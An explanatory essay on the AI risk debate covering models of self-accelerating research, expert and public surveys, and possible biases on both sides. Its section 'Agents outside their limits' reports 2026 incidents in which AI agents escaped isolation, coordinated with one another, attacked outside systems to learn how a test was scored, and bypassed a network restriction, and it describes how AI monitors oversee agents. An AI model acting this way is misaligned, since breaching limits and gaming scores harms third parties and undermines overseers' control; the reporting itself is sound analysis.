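Research can go twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it do research. Progress accelerates by itself if

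a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery that a 1% improvement in algorithms causes directly, b is the percentage change in AI capability that it causes, and c is the percentage change in the rate of discovery from a 1% rise in capability.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, c rises to 1 and the total to 1.2, so progress speeds up. But c could fall again if research had to wait for computing power, data or human judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

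This is why Cunningham and colleagues disagree with I. J. Good, who thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even fully automated research might slow down if discoveries got harder quickly enough. Research could also accelerate without being fully automated.

Using data available in September 2026, they calculated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated that each point had actually raised productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over 14 points, about a year's progress, 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in research productivity, and 15% to a sevenfold gain. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain, and they think the actual figure has been rising.

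METR's later report, which Tom Cunningham also worked on, is consistent with this, because the pace can double while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could get rapidly better at the optimisation that improves AI while remaining mediocre at running a clinic or managing a building site. AI progress would then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

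### What would tell the two accounts apart

AI's capabilities have risen quickly, its use has spread steadily, and its economic effects are small or disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this pattern for the first years of any general-purpose technology. The AI Futures Project's account also predicts it, because in that account the change begins inside AI companies and reaches ordinary firms only later. The evidence so far therefore counts against the view that AI would stall, but doesn't show which of the other two views is right.

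Some future observations would be more informative.

| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If a rapid change has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Stays near its present level or falls as bottlenecks appear | Keeps rising faster than staff and computing power can explain |
| AI's part in research | Assists people, who still choose the problems and judge the results | Makes the most important advances alone |
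| Code and finished software | The gap closes slowly, as firms reorganise | The gap closes within a year or two |
| Profits at firms using agents | Rise over a decade or more | Rise soon after agents spread |
| Jobs | Effects stay mostly in a few occupations | Effects reach experienced workers in many occupations |

The pace of research should give the earliest answer. On 10 November the AI Futures Project put METR's findings into its own model, and Globaia summarises the results. In the model, 2027 brings about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the speed-up was a single jump, and four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next. Anthropic's version of the index used to rise about 15 points a year, so it would rise roughly 30 points in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second. That difference should be visible even in fairly poor data, provided the benchmarks don't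 run out.

Outsiders will see a rapid change in time only if companies publish more. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Profits and employment would be easier to check, but by the time they moved sharply, the change would already be well under way.

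Both sides should accept that some evidence would count against them. If AI companies keep reporting a doubled pace for several years and software releases, profits and productivity still barely increase, the acceleration is probably confined to narrow tasks. If AI begins to make major advances in its own design without human help, it will be hard to argue that the limits on the speed of earlier technologies also apply to AI.

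### Agents outside their limits

The concern claim depends on both how fast AI improves and whether people can control it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without permission. In the largest, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got round a network restriction during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

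These incidents show that the barriers around AI systems at more than one company were weaker than their developers believed. OpenAI didn't establish that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack until a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had made the attack public. The incidents also show that a system can exceed its limits just by pursuing a good score, without any grander aim. Someone who thought such behaviour existed only in thought experiments should now take it more seriously.

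But agents in a hacking test have been told to hack, so when they break into the wrong target, it isn't good evidence that an agent doing somebody's accounts will attack a bank. OpenAI contained the agents once it found them and stopped the September training run, and the damage was far from catastrophic. A catastrophe would require systems that could keep control after people noticed, and these incidents didn't come close to testing whether AI systems could do that. The incidents also can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction, because nobody knows how such failures will change as models become more capable and developers learn from them.

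The scale of AI use makes rare failures more important. Globaia reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 and made over a billion decisions that month. If one in a million were seriously wrong, there would be more than a thousand serious errors a month. One automatic monitor blocks about one action in 47,000 before it happens, and people review those cases within a week. Another reads everything afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a person. Other software sorts the rest, so the company's control over its agents already depends on how reliably AI systems monitor one another.

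## Who accepts the premise, who rejects it, and why

Before about 2014, very few people took the premise seriously. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and in 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most AI researchers ignored them, and the AAAI panel that looked into worries about AI in 2009 wasn't convinced.

The profession wasn't unanimous, though. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a poll of four groups of experts that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and about a one-in-three chance that the results would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But fewer than a third of those invited replied, and two of the four groups came from conferences on AGI or the theory of AI.

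Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience in 2014, and funding followed. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field soon afterwards. The field was still small in 2018, when Garfinkel reported that AI received only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants. Most members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, didn't consider AI the top priority either.

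The worry became respectable in 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed the statement on extinction. That November, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Public interest then faded. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, people who predict disaster had been losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the attack on Hugging Face revived the debate. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

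### From critic to funder

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. He argued that engineers could build advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A far more capable system could answer much harder questions the same way. If so, the institute's plan for a powerful agent with carefully chosen goals might only add to the danger, since a small mistake in the goals could be fatal. He also thought the institute's scenario relied on too many separate assumptions, and noted that few people with impressive records had endorsed its work.

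By 2016 Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities, partly because he now put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He had also changed his mind about what experts' lack of interest meant. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he wrote that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combine technical and social questions that no branch of computer science has to answer for its own purposes. If no field is responsible for studying a danger, experts' silence is weak evidence that the danger isn't there, and a donor who funds work on it will be one of few.

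Yudkowsky and Bostrom had meanwhile answered the argument about tools. They replied that a program that can search for brilliant plans may find ones that are dangerous even if a person carries them out, and that people will often want a system that acts without waiting for approval. Companies now sell such systems, which supports the second reply. By 2022 Karnofsky was himself publishing warnings about AI catastrophe on Cold Takes.

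This removed his main reasons for ignoring the possibility of a catastrophe, though it doesn't show that one is likely. A modest probability was enough for a donor looking for large problems that others neglected. In 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, the group he had advised people not to fund.

Karnofsky's friends had changed along with his arguments. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two of its advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which both Amodeis had helped found. Outsiders can't tell how much his friends and the arguments each contributed to his change of mind. But he had published his objections in detail, so anyone can compare them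 with the replies and judge whether he was right to drop them.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so the answers predate the 2026 incidents. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it excluded those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 people remained.

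One question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds, on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, and calls this "moving horizon" bias. The latest figure falls within that range. But this bias alone would keep the predicted wait constant, and the wait shrank by 27 years over eight years, so researchers seem to have changed their minds.

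However, they don't seem to hold firm views about the date. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, their answer was 2098, 56 years later than their answer for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

In the most quoted question, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. News reports tend to leave out disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey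 all said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%.

Most researchers accept at least the weak form of the concern claim, since 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But they disagreed about slowing down. A faster pace of development would make 34% most optimistic, while 34% preferred a slower pace and 29% the current one. They also worried more about familiar harms, with 83% saying that the easier spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern,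 and just 3% named existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament between AI specialists and superforecasters, also keeps a standing panel. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable with electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. FRI set a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it does arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

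The median expert gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a much slower timeline than the heads of AI companies predict. It is still a forecast of great change within the lifetime of most people now alive. This suggests that typical experts accept that AI will shape the future and disagree mainly about when it will do so and how dangerous it will be.

### When sceptics and worriers argued at length

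FRI also tested whether thorough discussion would lead people to agree about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment with 22 people, half of them specialists worried about AI and half sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They read one another's arguments, debated them over several weeks, and searched together for cruxes.

Neither group changed its view much. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', so it is hard to attribute the disagreement to people not having heard the other side.

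The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

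As an invented example, suppose the worried person, now at 20%, would rise to 27% if evaluators found such abilities and fall to 17% if they didn't. The sceptic, now at 0.12%, would go to 0.3% or 0.1%. The worried person puts the chance of such a finding at 30%, and the sceptic puts it at 10%. If the true chance is 20%, the worried person will end up at 19% on average and the sceptic at 0.14%, so the gap shrinks by about one percentage point. Nearly all of that change comes from the worried person, who overestimated the chance of the finding. But if the evaluators do find the abilities, both people become more worried and the gap grows to almost 27 points.

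The groups disagreed far less about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their disagreement is therefore partly about timing. The sceptics expected slower change and more opportunities for people to respond before 2100.

FRI found that expectations for the next few years explained rather little of the disagreement and that differences in general outlook probably explained more. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before expecting a threat to the whole species, because such threats have been so rare. The worried group thought that building something more capable than people was so new that anyone who expected it to go well needed to provide the evidence. A test in 2030 can't refute either starting point. FRI studied only 22 people, so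 it can't show that other sceptics and worriers think this way, but its result fits the split in the 2022 tournament.

### What the public worries about

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A larger share, 63%, thought people might lose control of AI. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

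Many people apparently expect less progress from AI than experts do, and more harm. In a Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. The public's forecasts of progress were lower than those of FRI's experts on 71% of questions. For example, the median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the experts.

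Far fewer Americans raise AI as a concern when pollsters don't mention it first. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2025 the most common answers were the government, immigration and the economy, and technology of any kind rarely got more than 1%. If people think the end of humanity is somewhat likely, one might expect them to mention it.

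They may not be inconsistent, since a person can think something is likely and see nothing to do about it, or expect it long after the next election. But saying yes to a pollster also commits them to nothing, and "somewhat likely" can mean little more than "I've heard people say so". Polls about policy have the same weakness. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, but the institute campaigns for regulation, and respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other problems, such as food prices. The polls show wide sympathy for the weak form of the concern claim but give hardly any support to the strong form, in which AI comes before other problems.

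### Why sceptics might be biased

Yampolskiy also suggests why people make the objections he lists. The researchers and executives who build AI have careers, funding and share options that depend on nobody interfering with their work, and he compares them to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth. Someone who takes pride in being clever may not want to believe that a computer will soon be much cleverer.

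Money probably influences some sceptics. Andreessen invests in AI companies and Jensen Huang's company sells them chips. But money can't explain the scepticism of Timnit Gebru or Melanie Mitchell, who would lose nothing if AI companies had to stop work. Plenty of people with a financial interest in AI also say it is dangerous. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that his colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

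The point about self-worth is harder to test, and it also applies to people who accept the premise, since it is flattering to believe that one is among the few who can see the danger and save the world.

Yampolskiy also thinks many sceptics don't know the literature, and some evidence supports him. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to AI safety arguments. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the power-seeking argument that MIRI relies on. The least concerned experts were familiar with the fewest AI safety ideas.

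That doesn't show that reading would change their minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, reports that in 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, their figure should have been lower.

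Some of the firmest sceptics also know the subject well. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a deadly virus, because assembling one depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of every step right. Yampolskiy would probably class Xing among the "wrong experts", since he says that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as knowing about cement doesn't make someone an expert on emergency exits. He is partly right, but applying his standard strictly would leave only people who chose to work on AI safety, most of whom had accepted the premise before they started.

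### Why worriers might be biased

Garfinkel, who worked in the field himself, warned his own side in 2018 that interest in AI had become part of the culture of effective altruism, and that people talked about it for reasons beyond its importance. He thought outsiders were unlikely to correct effective altruists if they were wrong. Most AI researchers who came across the arguments found them implausible and moved on without writing a detailed reply, while non-experts kept quiet for fear of sounding stupid. Effective altruists were also unlikely to learn of their mistakes from results soon, because anyone trying to influence the distant future has to wait a very long time for results.

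Outside criticism is much less scarce now. Thorstad has examined the argument about power-seeking step by step, Narayanan and Kapoor have offered a rival account of the whole subject, and Jones has built the weak links into economic models. The field also has much more money than it did in 2018, so more people's salaries depend on the premise.

Garfinkel's most useful warning was about "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change. This has happened to some extent. In the standard scenario of 2014, a superintelligence emerges suddenly with a badly stated goal. That scenario now gets less attention than systems that learn to deceive during training, swarms of agents, and governments or companies that use obedient AI to seize power.

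People can change their reasons for a belief without engaging in motivated reasoning. Doctors still advise people not to smoke, and they have far more reasons than they had in 1950. Deep learning replaced the kind of AI that the early writers imagined, so we would expect the arguments to change too. A better sign of motivated reasoning would be that people never became less worried when an old argument failed. For example, modern language models interpret vague instructions well, which weakened the fear that nobody could explain human values to a machine. Someone who gave that fear a lot of weight in 2014 should have become somewhat less worried as a result, even if newer evidence then outweighed it. In the opposite direction, Karnofsky was a sceptic who did change his conclusion after his old objections failed.

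### Who joins the argument

The LessWrong post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the participants into three camps. "Doomers" fear the end of the world, "boosters" fear missing the benefits, and "realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI. Each pair of camps agrees on something the third denies. For instance, boosters and doomers both think AI is advancing very quickly, while realists disagree. At a 2023 public debate in Toronto, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell both argued against the claim that AI poses an existential risk, although LeCun expected great things from AI and Mitchell doubted that it was anywhere near dangerous.

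One reader of the post pointed out that people who think AI is neither advancing very fast nor especially risky seldom join the debate, because they find the subject less important. The economist Robin Hanson is an exception, though even he expects AI to be enormously important eventually. Someone who listens only to the debate will therefore overestimate how many informed people accept the impact claim.

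Several studies have put much the same question about extinction or disempowerment to different groups, and the answers depend heavily on who is answering.

| Who answered | How they came to be asked | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | They had published at leading venues | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | They had published at leading venues | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | They had chosen to attend | Between 40% and 60% |

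The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the high estimates partly to self-selection. Its survey also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from. Palisade admits the same problem with its interviews, because it found people through its own contacts and those on safety teams were more willing to talk. Nearly all of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. That makes them a sensible group to ask which risks matter most, but a poor one to ask whether experts in general are worried.

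AI Impacts tries harder than most to avoid overrepresenting researchers who worry about AI. Its invitations don't mention risk, it pays people to answer, and in 2023 about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Still, nine in ten of the researchers it contacted for the 2024 survey didn't reply. Even if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, their true share of the profession would still be 34%, instead of 51%.

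Bias can also go the other way. Frontier companies now publish less at academic venues, so AI Impacts probably reached too few of their staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found those in companies more inclined than academics to expect explosive growth. Company staff may know something academics don't, since they see unreleased models. They may also have joined because they already expected great things from AI, or have come to expect them because their colleagues do.

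### Causes and reasons

Explaining why someone believes something doesn't show that the belief is false. A patient may need an operation even if the surgeon who recommends it earns more by operating. Similarly, AI's effects could turn out to be modest even if Yampolskiy is right that some sceptics are protecting their careers, and AI could be dangerous even if people in AI safety enjoy the subject too much.

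The cause of a belief does matter to someone who is relying on another person's judgement instead of their arguments. How much an opinion should count depends on how likely the person would be to hold it if it were false:

odds after hearing the opinion = odds before × P(opinion, if true) ÷ P(opinion, if false)

Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is very dangerous at 10%. One adviser would warn of danger 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, because all their friends warn of it, so their warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. Another adviser would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't, so their warning should raise the original 10% estimate to 40%. The same calculation applies to reassurance, so a chip maker's confidence that all will be well deserves as little weight as the first adviser's warning.

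Opinions with a common origin are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement therefore adds very little to those surveys' findings. People are more independent than that, but a hundred researchers who formed their views from the same two or three books still provide weaker evidence than a hundred who formed theirs independently.
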